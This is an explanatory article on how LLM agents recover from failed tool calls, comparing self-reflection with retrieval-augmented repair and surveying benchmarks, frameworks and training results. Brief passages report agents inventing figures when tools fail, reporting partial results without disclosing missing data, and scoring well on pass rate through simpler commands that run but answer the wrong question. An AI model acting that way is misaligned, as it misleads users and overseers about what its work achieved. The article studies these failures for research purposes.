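# How LLM agents recover from failed tool calls: self-reflection and retrieval-augmented repair

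## Tool calls, execution errors and the two responses compared

A large language model (LLM) only produces text, so it cannot query a database, edit a file or restart a server by itself. An LLM agent runs the model in a loop with software that acts on its output. To take an action, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular web API, Python function or command-line program with particular arguments. Many of these calls fail. An argument may be wrong, the service may be down, or the call may refer to something that does not exist.

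The usual remedy is plain self-reflection, where the model sees the error and tries again. Retrieval-augmented repair, a newer method, also searches documentation and troubleshooting posts for passages that match the error and adds them to the model's context.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* stresses that the model never runs a tool itself. The harness, the software around the model, runs it. One pass through the loop goes as follows.

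1. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. Each tool comes with a schema, a machine-readable description of its arguments and their types.
2. The model replies with a tool call, for example `get_weather` with the location "San Francisco, CA".
3. The harness executes the call.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
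5. The model takes its next turn. Either it writes another tool call, and the loop goes back to step 3, or it answers the user and the loop ends.

In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes, when a call fails, the harness returns the error text in place of the result and sets the `is_error` flag to true. For example, the weather tool might return a connection error with HTTP 500, the standard code for a server-side fault. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) call the first request to the model that contains a failed result the "decision step", because the model's next action depends on it. Self-reflection and retrieval differ in the information the model has at that step.

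How much information a model has for repairing a failed call depends partly on how the programmer wrote the tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools. In its Python toolkit, if the programmer raises a `ToolError`, the model receives the error message. If the code crashes, according to MCP's *Handling errors*, the model receives only a notice that the call failed, and the details go to the developer's log.

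### Errors before and after execution

A harness can reject some bad calls before running them by comparing the function name with its list of tools and the arguments with the schema. It can also prevent schema mismatches by restricting the model's output, token by token, to arguments that fit the schema, as Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes. Post-execution errors are the ones that these checks do not catch.

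*Repairing Tool Calls Using Post-tool Execution Reflection and RAG* (Tsay, Wright and colleagues, 2025) takes its example from Kubernetes, open-source software that deploys, scales and manages applications packaged in containers, usually across a group of machines called a cluster. Operators and agents use its command-line program, kubectl, to inspect and change the cluster. An application runs in one or more pods, and namespaces group the pods in a cluster roughly as folders group files on a disk.

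An agent asked for the pods in the namespace `payments` might run `kubectl get pods --namespace payments`. The command is well formed, but if the cluster has no such namespace, inspecting the command could not reveal the problem, because the list of namespaces exists only on the cluster. By contrast, `kubectl list` fails because kubectl has no `list` command, and the agent could find that by checking the manual without contacting the cluster. The exit code, the number a command-line program returns when it finishes, does not distinguish these two kinds of failure. In a test script from Kubernetes (2022), `kubectl list` and a request for a nonexistent pod both exit with code 1, and only the error text differs.

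A schema also leaves out rules that depend on the state of the world. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025) describes a flight-booking tool whose schema can require a date in the form dd/mm/yyyy but cannot require that the date lie in the future, which only the tool's own code can check. The proposal objected that MCP's rules at the time let servers report such a rejection as a protocol error, which the client software did not pass to the model. It reports that the coding assistant Cursor would typically send a date in the wrong year three times in a row, with no information about why the call had failed.

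The current Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026), classes rejected arguments as "tool execution errors", which clients should pass to the model so that it can correct itself. Unknown tools and malformed requests remain protocol errors, which clients may also pass on, although the model is less likely to recover from them, according to the specification. The specification thus separates errors by whether the model can probably fix them, which is close to, but not quite the same as, separating them by whether they occur before or after execution.

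### Four kinds of error and what to do about each

Once a call has failed, the right next action depends on why. Woo and colleagues distinguish four kinds of error.

| Kind | Right response | API | Python function | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | Repeat the same call | A data service returns HTTP 503, "service unavailable" | A database function raises an error because the connection dropped | `kubectl` cannot reach the cluster during a brief network fault |
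| Fixable | Change the call | A booking service rejects a past date and returns today's date | An editing function rejects an empty `old_string`, the text to replace | `git push` fails on a new branch and prints the option to add |
| Unrecoverable | Stop and tell the user | A data service returns HTTP 403 because the agent has no access token | A function raises `PermissionError` on a protected file | `kubectl` refuses to delete a pod because the account lacks the right |
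| Ambiguous | Depends on context | HTTP 404: the record's ID may be wrong, or the record may be gone | `FileNotFoundError`: the path may be wrong, or the file may not exist yet | `kubectl diff` exits with code 1 because it found differences |

Repeating a call, as listed in the table, is right only where it does no harm. As Woo and colleagues point out, a timeout does not prove that the operation failed. Retrying a payment after a timeout may therefore charge the customer twice. An agent that stops should say plainly that the data is missing. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) explains that people or programs that use the output later can recover from an honest "the data is unavailable", but not from an invented figure that looks like a result.

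The kinds of error are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. Woo and colleagues wrote rules that sort errors by their wording and tested them on ToolMaze, a benchmark whose error texts they had not seen. The rules led to the right guidance for 29.8% of the explicit errors and the wrong guidance for 3.9%. They gave no guidance for the remaining 66.3%, because they skip uncertain cases. Exit codes could carry more of this information. Kubernetes' *kubectl return code normalization*, a design proposal, would give kubectl separate codes for problems such as a timeout, a lack of authorization and a missing resource. But some of these codes may be impossible to implement, according to the proposal, because the server sometimes returns the same "404 Not Found" for different problems for security reasons.

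A missing namespace can produce an error message that doesn't show whether the agent can fix the problem. *Cluster admin should not return blank when get resource from non-existed project* (XiaochuanWang, 2016) reports a bug in OpenShift, a platform built on Kubernetes in which a "project" is a namespace. An ordinary user who tried to list objects in a nonexistent project got a permission error. Taken literally, this error is unrecoverable, and the agent should stop. But if the real cause is a misspelt name, the agent should correct the spelling.

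### Silent errors

XiaochuanWang's actual complaint was that administrators with rights over the whole cluster got a blank result from the same command instead of an error. Jordan Liggitt, a developer, replied that this was intended, and that for such accounts Kubernetes lists a namespace's contents without first checking that the namespace exists. A listing that finds nothing counts as a success. In a test script from Kubernetes (2018), `kubectl get pods` in an empty namespace succeeds and prints "No resources found". The standard example of a post-execution error may therefore produce no error even after execution, depending on the account.

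A silent error is a wrong or empty result that a tool returns as if it had succeeded. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, drew attention to the problem with a deliberately broken calculator, among other tools, and argued that most failures of the tool itself, rather than those caused by bad input, come without an error message. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) offers a stricter definition with three conditions: the call appears to succeed, the information returned is incomplete or otherwise inadequate for the task, and neither the tool nor the agent adequately discloses the shortfall. For example, an API that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records meets all three if the agent then reports them without saying that the rest are missing.

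Ordinary code can also miss a failure that raises no exception. In a post on Amazon's support forum titled *except block is not working in try except in python*, a programmer asked why a script's error-handling branch never ran when a Kubernetes namespace was missing. Someone replied that Kubernetes returns an empty list with HTTP 200, the code for success, so the script had no exception to catch.

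Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, found this pattern in commercial APIs. One people-search service returned 28,417 matches when the seniority filter was `vp`, and zero when it was `vice_president`. When they wrote the company-size range with a hyphen instead of the required comma, the service silently dropped the filter and returned 160,884 matches, exactly as many as with no size filter. All these responses carried HTTP 200. Li and colleagues then ran twelve models on ordinary tasks against such services. In the 94 runs that ended on an empty result, the agents tried a different value in 12% of cases and never recovered a real answer. The researchers declare a conflict of interest because they work for Monid, whose service they used to reach the APIs, but anyone can check the individual responses, which are on record.

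Agents notice a fault in a tool call more often when it produces an explicit error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) inserted a single fault into multi-step tasks and recorded whether each of six models treated the result as a problem. They did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% with a plausible wrong value. The second figure overstates their ability to detect wrong values, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded. Telling two of the models to check every result did not improve detection. Sun and colleagues had earlier found that short warnings helped, but Kraishan notes that the models in that study were judging one output on request, not carrying out a longer task.

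Both self-reflection and retrieval-augmented repair normally start from an error message. A silent error starts neither.

### Reflection and retrieval

In plain self-reflection, the harness puts the failed call and its error into the conversation, often with a request to reason about what went wrong, and the model writes its next call. The model relies on the user's request, the error text and what it learned in training, with no retrieved documents or further training. This adds little overhead, works with any tool that returns readable errors, and is what most agents do by default. Anthropic's documentation, for instance, says that after an invalid call Claude will retry two or three times with corrections before apologizing to the user. However, Tsay and colleagues start from the observation that most agents fail to recover from tool errors.

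Retrieval-augmented repair is based on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the practice of searching a document collection and adding the best matches to the model's prompt. The search query consists of the user's request, the failed call and the error. These three items and the retrieved passages form the repair context, which a model uses to write a new call for the harness to run. Tsay and colleagues at IBM Research built a version called RAG-Repair and tested it on failed kubectl commands, using official manual pages and StackExchange questions as the documents. They argue that an agent usually has only a short description of a tool and the names and types of its parameters, which is rarely enough for troubleshooting, but that the full documentation of every tool would take up too much of the model's context window. Searching after the failure lets the model read only the pages likely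 to be relevant.

Whether retrieval is worth adding depends on why repairs fail. If the error message contained enough information but the model used it poorly, better prompting or training should help, and extra documents may only distract the model. If the model lacked a fact that wasn't in the message, more reflection won't supply it.

Agents can fail to recover because they don't act on the information they have or because they lack the information they need. Woo and colleagues found that most of the small and mid-sized open models they tested seldom repeated a call after a transient error, but nearly always did so when the same error appeared as a note in the user's turn. The agents in Li and colleagues' study lacked the information they needed. Looking for people who work in information security, they tried `security`, `cybersecurity` and `infosec` as the department, and each returned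 nothing. The closest term the service accepted was `it`, which neither their documentation nor the empty response indicated.

Whether reflection is enough to fix an error can depend on the model. In one of Tsay and colleagues' cases, a user wanted the alerts in a namespace, and the agent ran `kubectl get alerts`, which fails because Kubernetes has no resource of that name. Without documents, the small model Llama 3.1 8B replaced it with `kubectl api-versions`, which runs but lists something unrelated. Given the manual page for `kubectl get events`, Llama found the right command. GPT-4o, a much larger model, found it with or without the page, so reflection was sufficient. The smaller model seems to have lacked the information that the page supplied.

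### Pass rate and correctness

The `api-versions` repair also raises the question of what counts as a success, which Tsay and colleagues measure in two ways. The pass rate is the share of repaired calls that run without an error, which for kubectl means an exit code of 0. Correctness is the share that do what the user asked.

A repaired call can run without error and still return the wrong answer, as an invented example shows. A user asks which pods are running in the namespace `payments`. The agent misspells the name, runs `kubectl get pods --namespace paymnets`, and gets a permission error. It then tries to repair the call by leaving out the namespace and runs `kubectl get pods`. This command lists the pods in kubectl's default namespace and exits with code 0. The repair counts towards the pass rate, even though the user gets a list of the wrong pods. A model can therefore score well on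 this measure by switching to simpler commands that are less likely to fail.

The pass rate can also undercount successful repairs. `kubectl diff` exits with code 1 when it finds differences, so a repaired command counts as a failure even if it answers the user's question about how a local file differs from what is running on the cluster.

Researchers still use the pass rate because a machine can compute it over hundreds of calls. Judging correctness usually requires someone who knows the tool, and even then one request may have several equally good answers, so samples tend to be small. Tsay and colleagues measured the pass rate on 772 failed commands and judged correctness by hand on 25.

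## Plain self-reflection and how often it recovers

Plain self-reflection takes very little code, because the agent loop already sends every result back to the model, whether or not the call worked. The harness mainly has to decide when to give up. In pseudocode:

```
max_retries = 3
failures = 0
history = [user's request, list of tools]

repeat:
    reply = model(history)
    if reply is an answer to the user:
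        return reply
    result = run(reply)              # reply is a tool call
    add reply and result to history
    if result is an error:
        failures = failures + 1
        if failures > max_retries:
            return "stopped after repeated errors: " + result
    else:
        failures = 0
```

With `max_retries` set to 3, the harness allows four failed calls in a row, the original and three repairs. The loop doesn't check whether a new call differs from the one that failed, or whether a call that runs does what the user asked. Silent errors and useless repairs that run, such as Llama's `kubectl api-versions`, therefore follow the `else` branch and reset the counter.

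### Three versions of reflection

Harnesses differ in what they have the model write between a failed call and the next one. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models via Meta-Verification and Reflection Learning* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent looking up the weather in London on December 25, 2024. The agent sends the date in the wrong format, and the weather service replies that the date must be in YYYY-MM-DD format.

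The simplest version appends this error to the history and lets the model continue, which is how the ReAct pattern handles failures. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes ReAct as interleaving reasoning with actions, with the model using each result to update its plan. The model may reason about the date format before it sends `2024-12-25`, or it may send another call straight away.

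A harness can also require the model to diagnose the error before it retries. In *Failure makes the agent stronger*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) wrote a prompt that gives the model the user's goal, the tool's schema, recent messages, the failed call and the error. The model must reply with exactly one short reflection on the cause and one corrected call, changing only what it has to. For the weather service, it would write that the date format was wrong and then resend the call with the date reformatted. The prompt forbids any other reply, so it is poorly suited to unrecoverable errors such as a missing access right, where the model should be able to tell the user that it can't fix the problem.

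Reflexion, a method from 2023, has the model write down a lesson after a failed attempt and puts that lesson in the prompt for the next attempt at the whole task. For a failed tool call, the lesson might be "this service takes dates as YYYY-MM-DD". The method needs a signal that the attempt failed. According to the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), Reflexion took that signal from game environments and a code interpreter, but from the correct answers in one set of question-answering tests. Reflexion also suits tasks that can be restarted from scratch, which an agent cannot simply do after it has sent an email or deleted a pod.

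### What agent frameworks do after a failure

Agent frameworks are software libraries that supply a ready-made harness. When a tool call fails, some prompt the model for a new call, and others first retry the same call without prompting the model.

Google's *Reflect and Retry plugin for ADK* (Agent Development Kit) takes the first approach. The plugin intercepts a tool failure, gives the model guidance on reflecting and correcting the call, and allows three retries per tool by default. It normally counts failures within a single run of the agent, but the programmer can have it count them across all runs and users. When the retries run out, the Python version raises the original error, which the programmer's code must handle. The Go version by default returns an instruction to stop using the tool, so the model can still explain the problem to the user or try something else. If a tool reports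 a problem inside an otherwise successful result, the plugin does not retry unless the programmer adds a check for it, such as for a `status` field that reads `error`.

LangChain, another widely used framework, offers both approaches as "middleware", code that runs around each model or tool call. Its retry middleware sends the same call again up to two more times. It waits one second before the first retry and doubles the wait for the next, varying each wait at random by up to 25% so that many agents don't retry at once. The model receives the error only if these retries fail, and by default it can then try to recover. Repeating the call suits a brief network fault, but the middleware also retries any exception it cannot classify, so a call with a wrong argument may go out three times before the model receives the error.

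LangChain's separate *ToolErrorMiddleware* turns an exception into an error message for the model and does not retry the call. LangChain recommends it for letting the model correct its arguments and for replacing raw exception details with a message the programmer controls. The middleware handles only errors raised while a tool is running. If the arguments fail validation, an earlier component writes the model an error message before the tool starts.

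In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the programmer can supply a function that handles a tool's errors, or pass `None` to have the errors raised in the program. For its hosted Agents API, OpenAI advises developers that if a function that changes something may have succeeded before the connection dropped, they should check the outcome before running it again. A general retry counter like the one in the pseudocode doesn't include this check.

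### Why an error message changes the problem

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) tested models on reasoning questions and cast doubt on whether they could correct themselves at all. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again using the review, with no outside information about whether its answer was right. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two, while Llama 2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5% after two rounds. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Rewording the request for a review did not produce a gain.

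When the experimenters used the correct answers to decide when to stop, the same procedure raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.9% to 84.3%. Stopping at a right answer kept the model from changing it to a wrong one. Without the correct answers, GPT-3.5 kept its GSM8K answer 74.7% of the time, and it spoiled right answers more often than it fixed wrong ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They also noted that some gains in earlier work, including Reflexion's in question answering, had depended on access to the correct answers.

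An agent whose tool call has failed is in a better position than the models in these experiments, which misjudged whether there was anything to fix. The agent receives an error from outside the model, which shows that there is. Since it reflects only after a failure, it usually has no working call to break. The error message may also give the reason for the failure, as the weather service's did. Kamoi and colleagues surveyed papers up to May 2024 and found no convincing case in which a model corrected itself on general tasks using only feedback it had been prompted to produce. But they found wide agreement that self-correction works when the feedback comes from a reliable outside source, such as an interpreter that runs the model's code. In their account, models can use good feedback but struggle to produce it.

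Tool errors are still a weaker signal than the correct answers that Huang and colleagues supplied. A wrong call may not raise an error, and when it does, the message rarely contains the correct call. The 2023 result therefore applies more directly to silent errors, where the model has to notice the fault without help.

A fair test of reflection has to account for its extra model calls, which can improve results on their own. Huang and colleagues had several copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers to GSM8K problems, and accuracy reached 83.0% with nine responses per problem. Taking the majority answer from nine separate responses gave 88.2%. For tool calls, the equivalent control would be to generate several new calls without showing the model the error. Without this control, comparing results before and after reflection cannot separate the effect of the error message from that of another try.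 Kamoi and colleagues also warn against giving a system documents only when it corrects itself if it could have had them for its first attempt, because part of the improvement then comes from a needlessly weak start.

### Measured recovery rates

Three studies measured how often agents recover without training aimed at repair. Their rates run from under 1% to about two-thirds.

| Study | Where the errors came from | Models | What counted as recovery | Rate |
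|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Agents' own mistakes in desktop and web tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5 | The error stopped obstructing the task at some later step | 52% overall, 32.8% to 65.9% by model |
| Ma and colleagues | Mistakes in API calls that GPT-4 wrote on purpose | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | The model acknowledged the error and resolved it, as judged by GPT-4 | 29.7% to 51.1% |
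| Su and colleagues | Correct conversations that a program disrupted, with simulated error messages | Three small open models and three closed ones | A program accepted the new call | 0.7% to 9.6% on the first try |

Duan and colleagues built their dataset, ReInBench, from 1,259 recordings of agents working in browsers, documents and spreadsheets. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers then checked every one. They found 1,403 errors, and the agents resolved 725 of them without outside help. The median recovery took two steps from the start of the error on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78.

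ReInBench counts any wrong state that could lead to failure as an error, and many of these errors don't involve a rejected call. In one recording, an agent on an airline's website clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA". It noticed one step later and reopened the site three steps after that. No tool had returned an error message, so the agent had to see from the screen that something was wrong. ReInBench thus measures something broader and in some ways harder than repair after an explicit error. The agent also has more time, because a recovery counts however late in the recording it comes.

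Recovery depended heavily on the model. On desktop tasks where all three models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 52.7% and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%. GPT-5 recovered from 32.8%, but it ran in a different agent and on web tasks. The web recordings also lacked screenshots, so the annotators had less evidence that an error had gone away. The lower figure therefore does not show that GPT-5 is worse at recovering.

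Agents that recovered from only some errors were no more likely to complete the task than those that recovered from none. They completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. These are correlations, and easy tasks probably raise both recovery and completion. Duan and colleagues also found that after recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. They suggest that the earlier experience helped, but some types of error may also be easy to recover from every time.

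Since about half the errors resolved themselves, Duan and colleagues asked whether a harness could predict which ones would. Their predictor used up to five steps of the recording, ending at the error. It scored between 73% and 74% for each of the three models on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights resolved and unresolved errors equally. They did not test whether intervening based on these predictions helps agents finish more tasks.

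Su and colleagues' Tool-Reflection-Bench comes much closer to testing recovery from a failed call, and its success rates are far lower. Each of its roughly 1,000 test items starts with a correct conversation between a user, an agent and some tools. A program then breaks the conversation by making a call too early, repeating a call, leaving out a necessary call or corrupting the arguments. A language model writes a plausible error message, and the model under test must produce the repair. Qwen3 4B did best of the untrained models, with 9.6% repaired on the first try. The rate was 6.1% for GPT-4o-mini, 3.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.7% for Llama 3.1 8B.

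The way Su and colleagues constructed the items may explain part of these low figures. To create a call made too early, they take the last tool used in the original conversation, call it with no arguments at the start, and add an error. The reference repair is the first call of the original conversation, which may use a different tool. If it does, a model that fills in the missing arguments, as the error seems to require, will not match the reference. To get such an item right, the model has to plan the whole task as well as fix the failed call.

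RefineToolBench, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues, has 910 cases. In most, GPT-4 wrote a request and a faulty call, for instance one with a wrong parameter or API name. In the others, it inserted a wrong tool or argument into a longer sequence of calls. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 29.7% of the errors, Qwen2.5 7B 35.4% and GPT-4 51.1%. The models fixed most of the errors they acknowledged. GPT-4, for example, acknowledged 54.2% of the errors, slightly more than it corrected. This fits Kamoi and colleagues' view that recognizing a mistake is harder than fixing it, although here the models often had an error message to help them.

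Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B took both of these tests. Llama scored 29.7% on one and 0.7% on the other, and Qwen scored 35.4% and 2.4%. Differences between models cannot explain these gaps, because the same models took both tests. The tests differed in their errors, their scoring and the procedure around the model. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether the agent had handled the error properly, which allows for several valid repairs, while Su and colleagues used a program to check the parameters of the new call.

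The definitions of recovery also conflict. Ma and colleagues count a correction only if the model clearly acknowledges the error. In ReInBench, 172 of the 725 recoveries (about a quarter) came without any visible sign that the agent had noticed a problem, so they might not have counted under that definition. The three percentages are useful for comparing models or methods within one study, but none of them is a general recovery rate for self-reflection. The two API studies also used small open models, closed models of the GPT-4 generation or earlier, and small versions of later closed models, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest current agents.

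### What training adds

Training a model to use tools can make it worse at recovering from errors. ToolLLM trains open models on ToolBench, a large collection of example API calls. When Ma and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, the share of errors the model corrected fell from 29.7% to 7.8%. For Qwen2.5 7B, it fell from 35.4% to 9.1%. The trained models repeated their mistakes, and ToolLLM abandoned more than a quarter of tasks after errors. In the weather example, it failed to change the date even though the service's response had specified the format.

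Ma and colleagues blame poor recovery on training with only successful examples, which never show a model what to do after an error. Their own results suggest that poor-quality examples caused much of the problem. By their count, 74.4% of ToolBench's call sequences had faults such as wrong parameters or missing calls. They built a cleaner set of 11,765 sequences, using GPT-4 to check the APIs, the requests and each step. After training on this set, with no added examples of repair, Llama corrected 49.2% of errors and Qwen 50.4%. Other parts of the system, such as writing the calls as Python functions, may also have contributed to these results.

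To teach repair itself, they let the model make its own mistakes:

1. Take a verified sequence of calls and pick a step at random.
2. Have the model attempt the next action several times and run each attempt.
3. Keep the attempts that fail or do not help with the task, together with what the tool returned.
4. Have GPT-4 explain each mistake and plan the correction, using the next call in the verified sequence as the right answer.

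This produced 3,625 examples of an error, a reflection and a correction. The final model, Tool-MVR, was trained to reproduce the example outputs in both sets (supervised training). It corrected 57.6% of errors when built on Llama and 58.9% when built on Qwen. The repair examples therefore added about eight percentage points. On a separate benchmark, they also raised the share of whole tasks completed from 76.2% to 83.8% for the Qwen version, but only from 78.8% to 80.5% for the Llama version. GPT-4 helped write the training data and the test errors and also judged the results, so some of the improvement may come from learning to produce the kind of reflection that GPT-4 recognizes.

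*ToolReflection* (Polyakov, Alimova et al., 2025) also trained models on their own errors and corrections, using feedback from real APIs. It reports that overall success rose by 25.4% on a test with unfamiliar tools, 56.2% on a harder version of that test, and 4% on a set of multi-step tasks. These figures could be percentage points or relative gains, and they measure success on whole tasks rather than the share of errors repaired. In the paper's error analysis, the trained models recovered from wrong calls much more often, even when the API's documentation was incomplete or wrong.

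Su and colleagues made about 5,000 training examples the same way as their test items, by breaking correct conversations. A language model compared each broken call with the original and wrote a short diagnosis, and two annotators spent 18 days editing the diagnoses. The correct repair needed no editing, since it was the original call.

They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries repairs and learns from a score. For each example, the model wrote four responses, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. The score is

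reward = S × F

where S measures the content and F the format. S is a weighted average over the parts that the reference answer contains. The diagnosis earns between 0 and 1 for its similarity in meaning to the reference diagnosis, and so does any final message to the user. The calls earn 1 if every tool name and argument matches the reference, in any order, and 0 otherwise. F lowers the score for missing parts, extra parts or the wrong number of calls. As an invented example, suppose that the diagnosis and the calls carry equal weight. A response with a diagnosis that scores 0.8 but one wrong argument would have S = (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4.

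Because almost every call early in training contains some mistake, a strict score would give the model little to learn from. When the reward falls below a threshold, the method replaces it with a score based on how closely the whole response resembles the reference, so a nearly correct call still scores higher than a badly wrong one.

Training raised the first-try repair rate from 0.7% to 4.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 2.4% to 9.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 9.6% to 14.9% for Qwen3 4B. The trained Llama still trailed GPT-4o-mini's first-try rate of 6.1%, although Su and colleagues write that their trained models outperform the closed ones. When models had five tries per item and only one had to succeed, training raised Llama's rate from 6.8% to 26.4%, but Qwen2.5's only from 8.0% to 11.4%.

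For Llama, they also compared reinforcement learning with the prompt that demands a diagnosis and with supervised training.

| Llama 3.1 8B | One try | Three tries | Five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.7% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Prompt that asks for a diagnosis | 1.5% | 9.3% | 12.6% |
| Supervised training | 3.2% | 12.4% | 16.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 20.5% | 26.4% |

The prompt roughly doubled the repair rate without any training, but the rate remained very low. Supervised training did better, and reinforcement learning did best, which suggests that the model learned something from trying repairs that it did not learn from copying them. Reinforcement learning took about eight hours on four A100 GPUs. Because these results come from one small model and one benchmark, the ranking of the methods is more informative than the exact gaps between them.

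The columns for several tries need some caution. If three tries were independent repeats of the single try, the success rate could at most triple. Llama's rate rose more than that, from 0.7% with one try to 5.1% with three before training, and from 4.7% to 20.5% after reinforcement learning. With about 1,000 items, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The later tries probably differed from the single one, perhaps in how much randomness the model used or in whether it saw its earlier attempts. The single-try rates are a safer basis for comparison, and they are more relevant when a wrong repair can do damage.

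Because the training and test items contain the same four kinds of disruption, a model could also improve by learning what the benchmark's errors look like. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, an outside benchmark, is a better check. Its multi-turn part counts a conversation as correct only if every turn passes. On that part, Llama rose from 5.1% to 7.1%, Qwen2.5 from 11.0% to 14.9%, and Qwen3 from 16.3% to 20.8%. The training therefore carried over to other tasks, but these whole-conversation scores don't show how much of the gain came from repairing errors. The models improved least on conversations in which a function they needed was missing at first. Qwen3 went from 19.0% to 19.5% on these, or one more conversation out of 200. Su and colleagues infer that choosing the right tool remains harder than correcting the arguments of a plausible one. They trained only models with 4 to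 8 billion parameters, and caution that much larger models may have less room to improve.

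## Why a model repeats the call that has just failed

The retry loop works only if a model becomes less likely to repeat a call after seeing it fail. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and found that the record of a failed call made all six more likely to write that call again. Most of the increase came from having the call's text in the conversation, and the wording of the error message had little effect.

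### Corrective gain

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The probability of a whole call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Gumaan uses this to measure how a failure record affects a model without having to wait for the model to act:

corrective gain = log P(failed call before the attempt) − log P(failed call after the failure record)

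The first term uses the conversation up to the attempt, and the second adds the failed call and its error message. A positive gain means this addition made a repeat less likely, as intended, while a negative gain means it made a repeat more likely, which Gumaan calls "feedback inversion". The gain is measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm), so a gain of −1 means the call became about 2.7 times as likely.

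A failure record puts the text of the call into the conversation, where the model can copy it, and also tells the model that the call failed. To separate these effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded.", which doesn't reveal whether the call worked. This gives two terms:

copying = log P(failed call after the neutral reply) − log P(failed call before the attempt)

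meaning = log P(failed call after the error message) − log P(failed call after the neutral reply)

When we add them, the neutral-reply terms cancel, which leaves the corrective gain with its sign reversed:

copying + meaning = −(corrective gain)

For SmolLM2 1.7B, the largest model in the test, the copying term was 11.67 nats and the meaning term was 2.24, so the gain was −13.91. If the model had used the error message to avoid the call, the meaning term would have been negative. Clearer error messages can change only the meaning term, so if copying is the main cause, the harness has to change how it handles the text of the failed call.

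### Results for six small models

The test calls came from ToolShed, a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars, messages and unit conversion. Gumaan took correct calls and broke each in one way, for example by leaving out a required argument or writing `find_contacts` for `find_contact`. The set of broken calls was fixed so that the larger models did not face harder errors that they had made themselves.

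The failed call's log-probability rose by an average of 17.38 nats, or 1.03 per token, so each of its tokens became about 2.8 times as likely on average. Gumaan also compared four candidates for the next call: the failed call, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of their total probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The correct call also became more likely, because it shares most of its tokens with the failed one, but the failed call's log-probability rose by about 13 nats more.

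Under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token, the models reproduced the failed call exactly on an average of 19% of items after the failure and on none before it. The rate after the failure was 43% for SmolLM2 135M and 27% for SmolLM2 1.7B, but zero for Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B.

Copying accounted for 83% of the effect. The meaning term was slightly positive, perhaps because an error message often repeats the names of the tool and the argument. Gumaan repeated the test with three of the models on Python programs with real interpreter errors. The gain was again close to −1 nat per token, but the meaning term was slightly negative. The models therefore made some use of the interpreter's messages, but not nearly enough to offset the copying.

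Gumaan then changed one thing at a time in the failure record, using SmolLM2 135M and Qwen2.5 0.5B.

| Change to the failure record | Change in log-probability of a repeat (nats) |
|---|---|
| Error shortened to the name of its category | −0.28 |
| Error expanded with the tool's signature and a corrective hint | −0.20 |
| Instruction added not to repeat a failed call | +0.07 |
| Error message quotes the failed call | +0.71 |
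| Same call fails twice | +3.33 |
| Same call fails three times | +4.03 |
| Record shows a different wrong call instead | −13.71 |
| Short description of the failure replaces the call and error | −16.37 |
| Bare marker that an attempt failed replaces the call and error | −18.62 |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero, even though the expanded message named the argument the model should have used. Quoting the call in the error message, as Python tracebacks often do, made a repeat somewhat more likely. Removing the call from the record eliminated most of the effect. The bare marker worked at least as well as the description, so the benefit came from removing the text, not from Gumaan's wording of the diagnosis. The model may still need the diagnosis to write a better call.

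Under greedy decoding, none of the models would have produced any of the broken calls behind these figures before the attempt. In a working agent, the model has just chosen the call that failed, so the call's probability starts high and a failure record has more room to lower it. The negative gain therefore doesn't show that a working agent would repeat failed calls less often if the harness kept no record of them.

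### Less repetition without more solved tasks

Gumaan ran Qwen2.5 0.5B on 24 ToolShed tasks to see what happens when a model makes its own mistakes, using greedy decoding and allowing up to six steps per task. The runs compared six harnesses that treated failed calls differently. One change, a decoder ban, stops the model from completing any token sequence that has already failed as a call.

| Harness | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier one | Runs that end in a loop |
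|---|---|---|---|
| Standard record of call and error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Standard record and "do not repeat" instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Short description in place of the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Failed step deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Standard record and decoder ban | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Short description and decoder ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |

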